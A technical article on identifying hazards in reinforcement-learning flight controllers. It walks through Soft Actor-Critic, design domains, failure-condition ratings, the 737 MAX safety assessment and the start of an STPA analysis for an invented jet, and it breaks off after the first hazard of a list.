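# Hazard identification for reinforcement-learning flight controllers

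## Learned flight control, unstable flight and the vocabulary of hazards

A flight controller converts measurements of an aircraft's motion and instructions from the pilot or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. The elevator pitches the nose up and down, the ailerons roll the aircraft, and the rudder swings the nose left and right. Engineers have traditionally written the controller's rule for moving these surfaces by hand. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds the rule by trial and error. A program tries commands, usually in a simulator, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts the rule to collect more reward. Hazard identification is the search, well before a first flight, for ways such a controller could endanger an aircraft.

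The trained rule is usually called the policy. Here it is a neural network, a large formula with many numbers that training adjusts. The example is an invented business jet. Its policy holds pitch and bank and, at the pilot's command, recovers the aircraft from an upset, meaning an unintended departure from normal flight. All numbers for this jet are illustrative.

### One control step

*Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Dally and van Kampen, 2022) describes a controller for a simulated Cessna Citation 500 that runs 100 times a second. At each step, the attitude policy takes in nine numbers: the errors in pitch, roll and sideslip (the angle at which the air meets the nose from one side), the three rates of rotation, and the current commands to the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The policy passes these through two layers of 64 units and outputs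 three numbers between −1 and 1, one for each type of control surface. Software scales each number into a small change of surface angle and adds it to the previous command. Actuators move the surfaces, the airflow turns the jet, and the sensors supply the measurements for the next step.

Suppose the invented jet is pitched 5 degrees nose up and its target is 3. The policy outputs 0.5 on the elevator channel, which the scaling converts to 0.1 degree of nose-down elevator, so one step barely moves the surface. Dally and van Kampen limited each change to a hundredth of the actuator's limit because direct commands were noisy in early tests. A surface therefore takes about a second to travel from neutral to full deflection. A second policy sets the pitch target to hold altitude. A conventional auto-throttle controls speed, and the attitude policy does not control thrust.

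A gain-scheduled controller does the same job with a table. An engineer tunes a linear controller at each of several operating points, such as a particular speed and altitude. Each linear controller multiplies each error by a fixed number, the gain, and the gain-scheduled controller switches between these settings during the flight. Anyone can look up the gain at 200 knots and calculate how the jet will respond near that point. The Citation's attitude policy has about five thousand weights and biases, counting from its published layer sizes, and none of them alone is the pitch gain at 200 knots.

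Dally and van Kampen argue that gain scheduling relies on known dynamics and so cannot deal with sudden changes such as failures. However, their own policy trained only in a simulation of the healthy aircraft, starting at 2,000 metres and 90 metres per second. They call the method model-free because the algorithm never uses the equations of motion directly, but a model produced every flight the policy trained on. An error in that model ends up in the policy's weights, where it is much harder to find than in a gain table.

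### How Soft Actor-Critic trains the policy

Soft Actor-Critic, or SAC, is the algorithm behind both the Citation controller and the invented jet. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced it. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, then simplified it and automated its most delicate setting. The algorithm looks for the policy π that makes this sum as large as possible on average:

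Σ over time of [ r(s, a) + α · H(π(·|s)) ]

Here s is the state of the aircraft, a is the command (or action) and r is the reward. H is the entropy of the policy π, defined as the average of −log π(a|s). It is large when the policy spreads its commands widely in a given state and small when it nearly always gives the same one. The temperature α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. When α is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective. A positive α keeps the commands varied during training, so that the search does not settle on the first tolerable way of flying.

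α was hard to choose by hand because the right value depends on the size of the rewards, which changes as the policy improves. In the later version, the engineer sets a minimum for the average entropy and the algorithm adjusts α to meet it.

Several networks train together. The actor is the policy itself. For each state it produces the centre and spread of a Gaussian distribution, from which the program draws a command. The critics are two further networks, each of which estimates the total future reward, entropy included, that will follow a given command in a given state. Training pulls each critic's estimate towards a target:

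r + γ · [ min(Q₁, Q₂)(s′, a′) − α · log π(a′|s′) ]

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state s′, where a′ is a fresh command from the current policy. Q₁ and Q₂ are slowly updated copies of the two critics, which keep the target from changing abruptly. There are two critics because an actor trained against only one drifts towards the commands that critic overrates. Taking the lower of two independent estimates makes the actor less likely to gain from such errors.

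The discount factor γ is worth checking before such a controller is trusted to recover an aircraft. Dally and van Kampen used the common value of 0.99 at 100 steps a second. A reward one second ahead is then weighted by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a reward five seconds ahead by less than 1%. A loss of height ten seconds after a command hardly affects that command's score. This may do no harm when tracking a pitch angle, since the errors show up at once, but it can when recovering from a dive, where the consequences of a command can take seconds to appear. An engineer can raise γ or penalise the early signs of trouble, but must first recognise the problem.

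The replay buffer stores past experience. After every step, the program saves the state, the command, the reward and the next state, and training draws random batches from the buffer, so a single simulated flight can be used many times. This reuse reduces the amount of data SAC needs. The Citation's buffer held 50,000 steps at a time, or a little over eight minutes of flight. The buffer also shows the limits of the policy's experience. If no stalled flight ever entered it, the policy's behaviour in a stall is extrapolated from other flight conditions.

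Because a Gaussian sample can be any size and the elevator's travel is limited, SAC passes each sample through the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The calculation of log π needs a matching correction, because the squeezing changes the probability density of the commands. The bound keeps every output within its permitted size, but it doesn't prevent commands in the wrong direction, such as full nose-up elevator in a stall.

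After training, engineers normally switch off the policy's randomness. Dally and van Kampen set the noise to zero, so the policy outputs the centre of its distribution and the same measurements always produce the same command. Haarnoja and colleagues found that this generally earned more reward on a simulated four-legged robot, but cautioned that the mean action is not, in general, the one that earns the most reward, because the policy is trained for both reward and entropy. If the jet is upside down, for example, rolling left and rolling right are equally good, and a broad Gaussian over both could have its centre at no roll. SAC's update tends to favour one side, so this need not happen, but testers should check for it in the deterministic policy that will fly the aircraft.

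### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

A frozen policy keeps the weights it had at the end of training. It still responds to sensor measurements and may cope with a damaged aircraft, but it maps measurements to commands in the same way on every flight. A policy that learns online continues to update its weights during flight.

Online learning is attractive because the controller could adapt to a failure nobody foresaw, but SAC is poorly suited to learning online. The Citation's attitude policy needed about a million steps of training. At 100 steps a second, that is nearly three hours of flying, which is too long for a jet with a jammed rudder. Dally and van Kampen also cite a failure rate of 24% for an earlier design that used a quicker online method to control altitude as well as attitude. They produced what they call their adaptive response by retraining the policy offline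 on a simulation of the failed aircraft.

Whether a policy is frozen or keeps learning makes a large difference to hazard identification. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that a system that keeps learning may make different choices tomorrow from those it makes today, and that a safety argument is valid only as long as the predictions it rests on hold. Tests of a frozen policy, such as the invented jet's, remain evidence about the policy that flies. With online learning, the tests cover an earlier version of the policy, so the analyst has to examine the learning process too.

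### Two meanings of unstable flight

Engineers call an airframe unstable when a small disturbance grows unless something actively corrects it. Pilots and journalists may use the same word for an aircraft in an extreme attitude. The two conditions are independent. A stable airliner can roll past 60 degrees in the wake of another aircraft, and an unstable fighter can cruise straight and level for hours because its computers continuously correct disturbances.

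Instability in the engineer's sense has a simple law, at least while the disturbance is small. If a disturbance x grows at a rate proportional to its own size, then

x(t) = x₀ · exp(kt)

where x₀ is the starting size and k the growth rate. A negative k means that the disturbance dies away and the airframe is stable. For a positive k, the time to double follows from setting exp(kT) equal to 2, which gives T = ln 2 / k.

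If k = 1 per second, the doubling time is 0.69 seconds, and a disturbance of 2 degrees grows to 16 degrees in three doublings, or about 2.1 seconds. A controller running at 100 steps a second can act about 200 times in that period, but delays let the disturbance grow before the first correction takes effect. If sensor filtering and actuator lag delay the first correction by 0.2 seconds, the disturbance grows by 22% before then. If full elevator takes a second to arrive, as with the Citation's limited increments, the disturbance could grow by a factor of 2.7. The growth law also stops being reliable at large angles, because the aerodynamic forces no longer change in proportion to the angle.

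An ordinary business jet has a margin of stability that depends on where its weight sits. Dally and van Kampen give the example of 300 kilograms of payload moving from the front to the back of the cabin, which shifts the Citation's centre of gravity 0.25 metres aft. A sudden shift of this kind reduces the margin and can make the aircraft unstable, even when every part of the flight control system is working.

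The other meaning has an official vocabulary. According to ICAO's *Manual on Aeroplane Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2014), from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, an upset occurs when an aeroplane in flight unintentionally exceeds the parameters normally experienced in line operations or training. At least one of four conditions normally defines it:

- pitch of more than 25 degrees nose up
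- pitch of more than 10 degrees nose down
- bank of more than 45 degrees
- an airspeed inappropriate for the conditions, even within those angles

The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017) lists the same four conditions. They leave a fair margin around routine flying. According to FlightGlobal's *Flight upsets*, airliners normally climb at no more than about 17 degrees nose up, turn at about 25 degrees of bank, and rarely exceed 5 degrees nose down even in a rapid descent.

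However, ICAO's *Airplane Upset Prevention and Recovery Training Aid* (2017), produced with Airbus, ATR, Boeing, Bombardier and Embraer, drops these figures. It defines an upset as an undesired state marked by unintentional divergence from the parameters of normal operations, whatever the exact pitch or bank. The definition changed because instructors had been flying the simulator past the thresholds before handing over to the trainee, so pilots practised recovery but got little practice at intervening early. The 2014 manual had already partly allowed for early intervention with its category of a developing upset, which begins as soon as the aeroplane starts to diverge unintentionally from its intended path or speed.

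For a learned controller, the newer wording is a better guide to danger, because a jet banked at 44 degrees and rolling fast is in more danger than one holding steady at 46 degrees. The older figures are still useful for sorting test cases.

A stall shows why attitude alone is a poor guide. The angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the wing or aeroplane. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical value, then falls away as the wing stalls. By ICAO's definition, a stall can happen at any attitude and any airspeed. With the wings level and the air still, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch angle minus the angle of the flight path, so the invented jet, 5 degrees nose up but sinking along a path 13 degrees below the horizon, meets the air at about 18 degrees. If its wing stalls at 15 degrees, the jet has stalled at a pitch angle that would look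 unremarkable on the cockpit display. The Flight Safety Foundation highlights a passage in the ICAO manual stating that an unintentional stall is a form of upset even when pitch and bank stay within the thresholds.

Demir, Cilan and colleagues (2026) trained a SAC policy to recover a simulated jet trainer when the pilot asks for it. In *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning*, they describe a spin as a descent in which the two wings produce unequal lift and the aircraft rotates along a corkscrew path. Typically, the wing in a spin is stalled more deeply on one side than on the other, which keeps the aircraft rotating.

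### Hazard, failure condition, cause and loss

These four words overlap in everyday use, and confusing them quickly leads to errors in a safety analysis. An example flight can show how they differ. The invented jet is levelling off at 600 metres before landing. The policy is holding the nose 5 degrees up, as the pilot asked, and the pilot, who is controlling the throttles by hand, has left the engines at idle. The jet slows and begins to sink, and the wing stalls. The nose drops to 3 degrees. To correct the 2-degree error, the policy commands more nose-up elevator, which keeps the wing stalled.

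The loss is the jet hitting the ground and people dying. The hazard is stalled flight, a state of the aircraft that can lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Here the environment is 600 metres of air below the jet, which may be too little to recover in. At 10,000 metres the crew would have time to recover, but stalled flight would still be a hazard because it can lead to a loss in a worse environment.

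The failure condition describes the function and its effects. Here, attitude control wrongly holds the nose up through a stall, the aircraft loses height rapidly, and the crew must notice and take over. Engineers rate the severity of this condition on a scale from minor to catastrophic, regardless of its cause. The cause in this flight was that the policy received neither angle of attack nor airspeed and had never trained in a stall, and the pilot's use of idle thrust triggered the failure. A pitch sensor reading low or an elevator jammed nose up could have produced the same failure condition.

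Bragg and Habli define a hazard more broadly, as a potential source of harm, and an accident as the harm that follows when nobody controls the hazard well enough. Their example is a canister of high-pressure gas. The jet's fuel is a hazard on every flight under this definition, so the definition is not much help in designing a controller. A hazard defined more narrowly, as a state of the aircraft, translates directly into something the controller must prevent.

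In that flight, the sensors measured correctly, the computer evaluated the network exactly, and the actuator moved the elevator as commanded. An engineer who inspected every component afterwards would find nothing to replace. The gap in the inputs is realistic. The Citation's attitude policy receives neither angle of attack nor airspeed among its nine inputs, so nearly the same values can occur in healthy flight and in a stall. Dally and van Kampen built the policy to track attitudes and did not claim that it could recover from stalls, so the hazard would come from using it where the aircraft could stall.

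Demir and colleagues ran into the problem in their own simulations. Their first reward scored only the roll angle and the angle of the flight path, and the resulting policy gave oscillating commands. Adding a penalty for rapid changes of command smoothed the flying, though too heavy a penalty produced a policy that did not act at all. The smoother policy still exposed the pilot to frequent negative g, the force that lifts a person out of the seat, because the reward did not penalize it. They then ended any training run that went below −2 g. Starting from a nose-up attitude, the next policy levelled the flight path with the jet banked past 90 degrees and only then rolled upright, which kept negative g low. No part failed at any stage, and each policy did well by the reward it had. People who knew about aircraft had to identify what the reward left out.

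Bragg and Habli criticise the older habit in safety engineering of presuming that things go wrong because identifiable components fail or malfunction. A bad reward is a design error, and hand-written flight software has design errors too, which is why some of the methods for finding them predate machine learning. But an error in hand-written software is in a line of code that a reviewer can question, whereas the policy's mistaken rule for stalls is spread over thousands of weights that also produce the right answer in cruise. Nose-up elevator at 3 degrees of pitch is a good command in some aircraft states and a deadly one in others.

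## Describing the controller and rating its failure conditions

Judging a command such as nose-up elevator requires knowing the state of the aircraft, the function that triggered the command and how far the control surface may move. The safety team records these facts before starting its analysis. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance on assessing the systems of large aeroplanes, also begins by defining the system and its interfaces and identifying its functions. For a learned controller, the description also needs an operational design domain, the stated range of flight conditions in which the policy is meant to work.

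A first draft for the invented jet follows. Every number in it is illustrative.

| Item | First draft |
|---|---|
| Functions | F1: hold the commanded attitude. F2: recover from an upset at the pilot's command. |
| Inputs | Errors in pitch, roll and sideslip; three rates of rotation; current commands to elevator, ailerons and rudder |
| Outputs | A change of command for each type of surface, 100 times a second |
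| Authority | Per step, at most one hundredth of the travel from neutral to the stop; no control of thrust |
| Engagement | The pilot selects F1. A recovery button starts F2 at any time and sets the targets to wings level and zero pitch. A disconnect button ends either function. |
| Pilot's role | Sets targets and thrust, watches the flight, decides when to call for recovery, takes over by hand |
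| Design domain, F1 | From 30 m above the ground to 12,000 m altitude; 55 to 180 m/s; pitch −10 to +25 degrees; bank up to 45 degrees |
| Design domain, F2 | More than 300 m above the ground; pitch within 45 degrees of level; bank up to 120 degrees; no stalls or spins |
| Assumptions | The crew notices a wrong command and takes over within three seconds. Manual control works without the policy. |

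The authority limit slows the effect of a bad command but does not cap its final size. A single wrong output moves the elevator by at most 0.2 degrees, but a policy that repeats the error for a second moves it the full 20 degrees from neutral to the stop.

The draft also contains a contradiction. F2 covers recovery from upsets, which ICAO considers to include unintentional stalls, but the team excluded stalls from the design domain because the policy cannot detect them from its inputs. The engagement rule still lets the pilot press the recovery button in a stall, and nothing on the aircraft prevents it. The team could add sensors and retrain the policy, block the button, or rely on the pilot to recognise the stall. The flaw stays in the example for now because a real first draft would probably have a similar one.

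### The design domain and the states seen in training

A design domain must specify the relations among its parameters as well as the range of each. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. For example, the jet's minimum safe speed depends on its bank. To hold height in a turn at 45 degrees of bank, the wing must produce 1.41 times its normal lift, which raises the stalling speed by a factor of 1.19. A jet that stalls at 50 m/s with its wings level therefore stalls at about 59 m/s in the turn. The draft domain for F1 permits 55 m/s and 45 degrees of bank together, so it includes turns in which the jet would stall. A relation such as "speed at least 55/√cos(bank)" would exclude them by raising the minimum speed to 65 m/s at 45 degrees.

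An aerodynamicist can supply that relation from a textbook. Others are much harder to write down in advance, particularly those that depend on weather, and Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), derive the domain from recorded data instead. Their method centres a bell-shaped function on each recorded state xᵢ:

αᵢ(x) = exp[ −½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ) ]

The value is 1 at the recorded state and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the matrix Σᵢ. The method derives that matrix from the spacing between neighbouring records. It then combines the individual values into one score for any new state x:

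α(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − αᵢ(x))

For example, if two records give a state the values 0.6 and 0.5, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The engineers use held-back records to set the threshold so that no more than a chosen share of similar records, say 10%, would fall outside the domain. They can also supply states that must stay outside, and the method then narrows the nearby functions until those states score below the threshold.

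A simpler approach would draw the smallest convex shape around all the data, but that shape would also include gaps in the data. If the jet's training flights stayed near 2,000 metres or near 10,000 metres, the shape would include 6,000 metres, where the policy has no training data. Christensen and colleagues tested this on a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They withheld one region of the data, then checked how many points from that region each method included. The convex shape included 54.7% of them and the new method 4.2%. The new method's figure fell to 0.55% after the team supplied the region's states as counterexamples.

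The method wrongly rejects many states inside the known domain, though for a flight controller this is safer than accepting states outside it. On the same system, with 622,110 recorded states, more than 99% of the test states it accepted were in the known domain. But at the threshold meant to exclude 10% of similar records, it recognised only 59% of the states that belonged there, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain.

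A more serious limitation is that conditions can appear often in the data and still be unsafe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived domain includes any unsafe states in the recordings. This matters especially in reinforcement learning because a policy loses control many times during training, and its log contains each failure. The jet's team should therefore count a state as inside the domain only if the finished policy flew acceptably from it, and supply the failures as counterexamples. The team also needs a complete log, since the replay buffer keeps only the most recent steps.

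Once the domain is fixed, the team has to find out how much of it the flights have visited. According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for test data that cover the whole domain but leaves open how to demonstrate it. They propose a procedure:

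1. Merge parameters that describe nearly the same condition.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another.
3. Remove combinations that physics rules out or that cannot matter for safety.
4. Divide each parameter's range into bins.
5. Check every remaining combination of bins for at least one executed scenario.

Coverage is the number of visited combinations divided by the number required. Stefani and colleagues accept only a coverage of 1, so engineers turn any unvisited combinations into new scenarios.

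They tried the procedure on a version of the same vertical collision-avoidance system. Full binning gave 55,296,000 combinations. Treating the previous advisory and the other aircraft's vertical speed as fixed cut this to 192,000. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft could not meet in the time available. For example, with 10 seconds left and a maximum closing speed of 3,200 feet a minute, an aircraft more than about 630 feet above or below cannot come within 100 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart, which left 76,416 combinations. Existing simulations, with 1.97 million rows of data, covered 2,001 of these, or 2.62%. Those simulations were run for other purposes, so the low figure is not a fault in the system, but it shows that even a large dataset can cover only a small share of the possible combinations.

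Two of the reductions need care to copy. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed saves a lot of work, but the result then applies only when that aircraft is in level flight. Removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart assumes that they will keep doing so, but a wrong advisory could send one back towards the other. The jet's team should likewise keep states in which the bank is already shrinking, because the policy's next command may roll the jet the wrong way.

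Dividing the jet's altitude, airspeed, pitch, bank, angle of attack and three rates of rotation into ten bins each gives 100 million combinations before any reduction. The Citation's policy trained for about a million steps, so it could have visited at most 1% of them, and the true share would be far lower because the jet stays in the same bins for many steps in a row. The team should compute this share separately for training and testing, because the policy extrapolates in combinations missing from training, and nobody has checked its behavior in those missing from testing. The calculation must use the simulator's full record of the aircraft, because the policy's inputs omit several of these quantities.

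Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered after one scenario, even if the system behaved badly in that scenario. They call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### Severity classes and probability targets

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules limits how often a failure condition may occur, based on how severe its effects are. The FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (August 2024) amended the section and made "hazardous" a separate class. The classes and figures now match EASA's. The targets below are order-of-magnitude values for the average probability per flight hour.

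| Severity class | Typical effects | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins; slightly more work for the crew; some discomfort | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; distress and possibly injuries in the cabin | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins; a crew too burdened to be relied on; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ or less |
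| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |

A condition with no effect on safety has no target, and the applicant need not calculate a probability for a minor one.

The strictest figure, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, goes back to Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹. The figure rests on rough estimates, and the FAA treats it as an aid to judgement. Meeting it does not make a condition acceptable if experience shows that the condition can happen. A separate rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, however improbable that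 failure is.

These rules also apply when a policy gives a dangerous command while every component works. The FAA's definition of a failure condition covers the effects of failures or errors, and errors include mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. An inadequate reward or a training set without stalls is such a mistake. The rule does not cover an aeroplane's inherent stall characteristics, but it covers a stall warning system that the aeroplane needs for certification. By the same logic, it would cover a system whose stated function is to recover the aircraft.

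### Rating FC-1 to FC-4

The functional hazard assessment (FHA) starts from the functions, without yet considering how the software performs them. For each function, the team asks what would happen if it were lost, malfunctioned with or without a warning, or started unintentionally. The team considers the effects on the aircraft, the crew, the other occupants and people on the ground in each phase of flight. Engineers, pilots and flight-test staff do this together early in the design and revise the results as the design changes.

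For the jet, these questions lead to four failure conditions. All the ratings are illustrative judgements.

| Failure condition | In cruise at 10,000 m | On approach | Rating carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-1: loss of attitude control | Major | Hazardous | Hazardous |
| FC-2: undetected erroneous surface command | Hazardous | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| FC-3: recovery that fails or worsens the upset | Hazardous | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
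| FC-4: uncommanded recovery | Minor | Hazardous | Hazardous |

**FC-1.** In cruise, the crew hears an alert and flies the jet by hand, which significantly increases their workload. In cloud at 60 metres, the same takeover leaves little height to recover from a clumsy correction. Both ratings hold only if manual control works without the policy. If it did not, the rating would be catastrophic at any height, because the jet could not continue to a safe landing. An unstable airframe would also make the rating more severe, since the crew would have to take over within a few doubling times.

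**FC-2.** The severity of this failure depends mostly on height. Suppose the jet is flying level at 90 m/s when the policy drives the elevator nose down. The surface takes a second to reach the stop, and three seconds after that the pilot takes over. If the flight path has steepened steadily to 15 degrees below the horizon by then, the jet has lost about 47 metres. It loses another 56 in a pull-out at half a g more than level flight needs. At 10,000 metres, losing roughly 100 metres is frightening but survivable, and the danger is mainly to people not wearing seat belts. At 60 metres above the ground, the jet crashes before the pull-out is complete.

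**FC-3.** The pilot calls for recovery because the aircraft is already in trouble, so a failure leaves the crew with the original upset, less height and possibly a worse attitude. They may still have time to recover by hand at 10,000 metres, but probably not at 600 metres.

**FC-4** is the recovery mode starting by itself. In a gentle cruise turn, the mode levels the wings and the pilot disconnects it. On an approach that curves around a hill, leveling the wings points the jet at the hill. The team rated this hazardous and not catastrophic because the crew would feel the jet roll out of the turn and could disconnect the mode in time. A simulator trial should test that assumption.

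The FAA requires the team to treat flight phase as an intensifying factor wherever it makes the outcome worse, so the last column uses the approach rating. The team also cannot average a short period of danger over a long flight. For a condition that matters only in one phase, the FAA's method divides the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's length. Suppose FC-2 has a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ in the final minute of each flight, and the average flight lasts four hours. The FAA's method gives 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which misses the target even with the factor of three that the FAA permits as "on the order of". Dividing by four hours instead would give 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would appear to meet the target.

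The assessment must also consider combinations of failure conditions. F1 and F2 run on the same policy, so a computer fault that disables attitude control also disables recovery. If the crew then loses control in turbulence, the recovery button will not work, which can make the combination more severe than either condition alone.

### The budget for a failed recovery

FC-3 can happen only when an upset has occurred and someone has called for recovery. Its probability per flight hour is therefore

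P(FC-3) = rate of upsets needing recovery × P(recovery fails, given such an upset)

If such upsets occur at an illustrative rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour and the target is 10⁻⁹, the probability that recovery fails can be at most 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻³, or one in 1,000 demands. That allowance has to cover everything recovery depends on, including the sensors, the computer, the actuators and the policy. If the team reserves half of it for hardware, the policy can fail at most once in 2,000 demands. The team has to determine during the simulation work whether testing can support such a claim.

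Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a similar allocation for a neural network that detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, allows missed signs to cause a lost alert with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai assumes two signs in an average four-hour flight, so the allowance for each sign is half that, 2 × 10⁻⁴. Because the network is needed on every flight, each demand gets a smaller share of the target. The jet's recovery function may be needed only once in a million hours, so its allowance per demand is much larger than the hourly target.

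The rate of demands deserves as much scrutiny as the policy. The FAA lists two accepted values for flight conditions that result in a stall: 10⁻⁵ per flight, from in-service observation, and 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, from a Dutch study. If every flight lasted an hour and stalls were the only upsets, the first value would allow one failed recovery in 10,000, and the second would allow one in 50. Both values describe aircraft without a learned controller, so the rate would be higher if the policy itself caused upsets.

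The meaning of "one in 1,000" also differs from its meaning for hardware. A valve may work on Monday and jam on Tuesday under the same conditions. A frozen policy does not vary in this way, so it has a probability of failure only because its inputs do. Pai defines this probability as

P(failure) = Σ over inputs x of 1(x) · Pr(x)

where 1(x) is 1 if the model responds wrongly to x and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs. The same idea applies to whole recoveries if x stands for the upset at the start. Suppose that one upset in 20 is a stall and that the jet's policy fails in every stall and succeeds everywhere else. Its failure probability is 0.05, which is 50 times the budget, even though it recovers the jet 95% of the time. The figure would change with the mix of upsets while every weight in the network stayed the same.

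#### When one fault causes both events

The equation for FC-3 is always true if the second factor is the probability of failure in the upsets that occur. The mistake is to measure that factor only in upsets with healthy equipment, such as encounters with another aircraft's wake, and then apply it to all upsets.

Both functions use the sensor that measures bank. If a fault makes it read 50 degrees of left bank while the jet is flying level, F1 rolls the jet to the right until the reading is zero, which leaves the jet banked 50 degrees to the right. The pilot sees the horizon tilt and presses the recovery button. F2 aims for wings level, but the sensor already reads zero, so F2 does nothing. The probability that recovery fails in this upset is 1, not one in 1,000.

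If the fault occurs at 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, again an illustrative rate, the total becomes

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ + 10⁻⁷ × 1 = 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

which is about 100 times the target. Improving the policy hardly helps, because almost the whole total comes from the second term. The design also breaks the rule against single failures, since the FAA counts any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent as one failure.

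A flight condition and a system failure can share a cause even when no part is broken. In the earlier example flight, the policy held the nose up through a stall. If the pilot then presses the recovery button, the same network receives the same kind of inputs, so the error that deepened the stall may also prevent recovery. Ice on the wing could also be a shared cause, because it can both cause a stall and change the aerodynamics from those the policy learned in the simulator. The FAA expects the applicant to account for such dependencies before multiplying the probability of a flight condition by that of a system failure.

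Multiplying the probabilities is not enough, even when the events are independent. The FAA generally does not accept a single failure that becomes catastrophic in combination with an operational or environmental condition. It makes exceptions for conditions that are extremely remote (about 10⁻⁷ per hour or less) and for those outside the normal flight envelope. The jet's upsets, at 10⁻⁶, are too frequent for the first exception, but many might qualify for the second. The team should settle this with the regulator before it designs a recovery system around one computer.

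### Pilot response and the Boeing 737 MAX

Several of the jet's ratings assume that the crew will notice a problem and act. The FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error. Instead, the analysis may assume the crew responds successfully if the signs of a failure are recognisable and the response does not overload them. The assumption therefore has a large effect, because the analysis tends to give a doubtful response either full credit or none.

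Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX shows what can follow. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false angle-of-attack reading activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) examines Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS. Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in the normal flight envelope as major. It assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser movement and counter it with the control column and trim, or with the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing checked the rating with pilots in a simulator,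 but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a failed angle-of-attack sensor. The test pilots therefore faced only the stabiliser movement, whereas in the accidents the false sensor reading also triggered the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The accident crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

The rating then affected the design, because a major condition is allowed to occur about 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one and to result from a single failure. Indonesia's transport safety committee concluded in its 2019 final report on the first accident that the incorrect assumptions about crew response, together with an incomplete review of the cockpit effects, had led to the acceptance of a single sensor. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out that design, because no single failure is allowed to cause a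 catastrophic condition.

Boeing's trials examined how pilots responded to the stabiliser's movement regardless of its cause, following the usual FHA practice of rating effects independently of their causes. This works for the aircraft's motion, but the cause also determines which alarms sound, which displays are wrong and how quickly a pilot can make sense of them. An assessment that relies on the crew's response therefore has to check that response for each important cause.

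The FAA's 2024 guidance implements an instruction from Congress to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. An applicant who relies on the crew must verify that the system provides the expected indications and that pilots will recognise them and can finish the required actions in time. The applicant must also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

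For the invented jet, this affects the hazardous rating of FC-2 in cruise, which assumes that the pilot takes over within three seconds. A fair trial of that assumption would feed the false bank reading to the policy and to every cockpit display that uses the same sensor. At night or in cloud, the pilot might then see a level horizon on the display while the jet banks 50 degrees, and have no reason to take over. If crews in the trial fail to take over before the jet is beyond recovery, FC-2 is catastrophic in cruise as well.

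## Finding unsafe control actions

Rating an erroneous surface command as catastrophic determines how much protection the jet needs against it. The safety team must still find out which commands are erroneous in which aircraft states, and how the policy or the pilot could come to give them. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to answer such questions, starting from the view that many accidents come from inadequate control rather than broken parts. An analyst using STPA describes the aircraft as a set of human and software controllers that send commands and receive feedback, then looks for commands that could lead to a loss, including commands from equipment that works as designed.

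The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions and explains how each could occur. "Control action" is the handbook's term for a command.

### Losses, hazards and controllers

A loss is anything the people with a stake in the aircraft find unacceptable. The invented jet's team starts with two: people die or are hurt (L-1), and the jet suffers damage (L-2). Each hazard, besides being a state of the aircraft that can lead to a loss, must be one the designers want to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" fails that test, since nobody would build an aircraft to avoid it. A frozen pitch sensor isn't a hazard either, because it is a cause inside one component, and listing it this early would steer the team towards broken parts. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about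 seven to ten hazards at most. The jet's has three:

- H-1: The jet is in stalled flight. [L-1, L-2]
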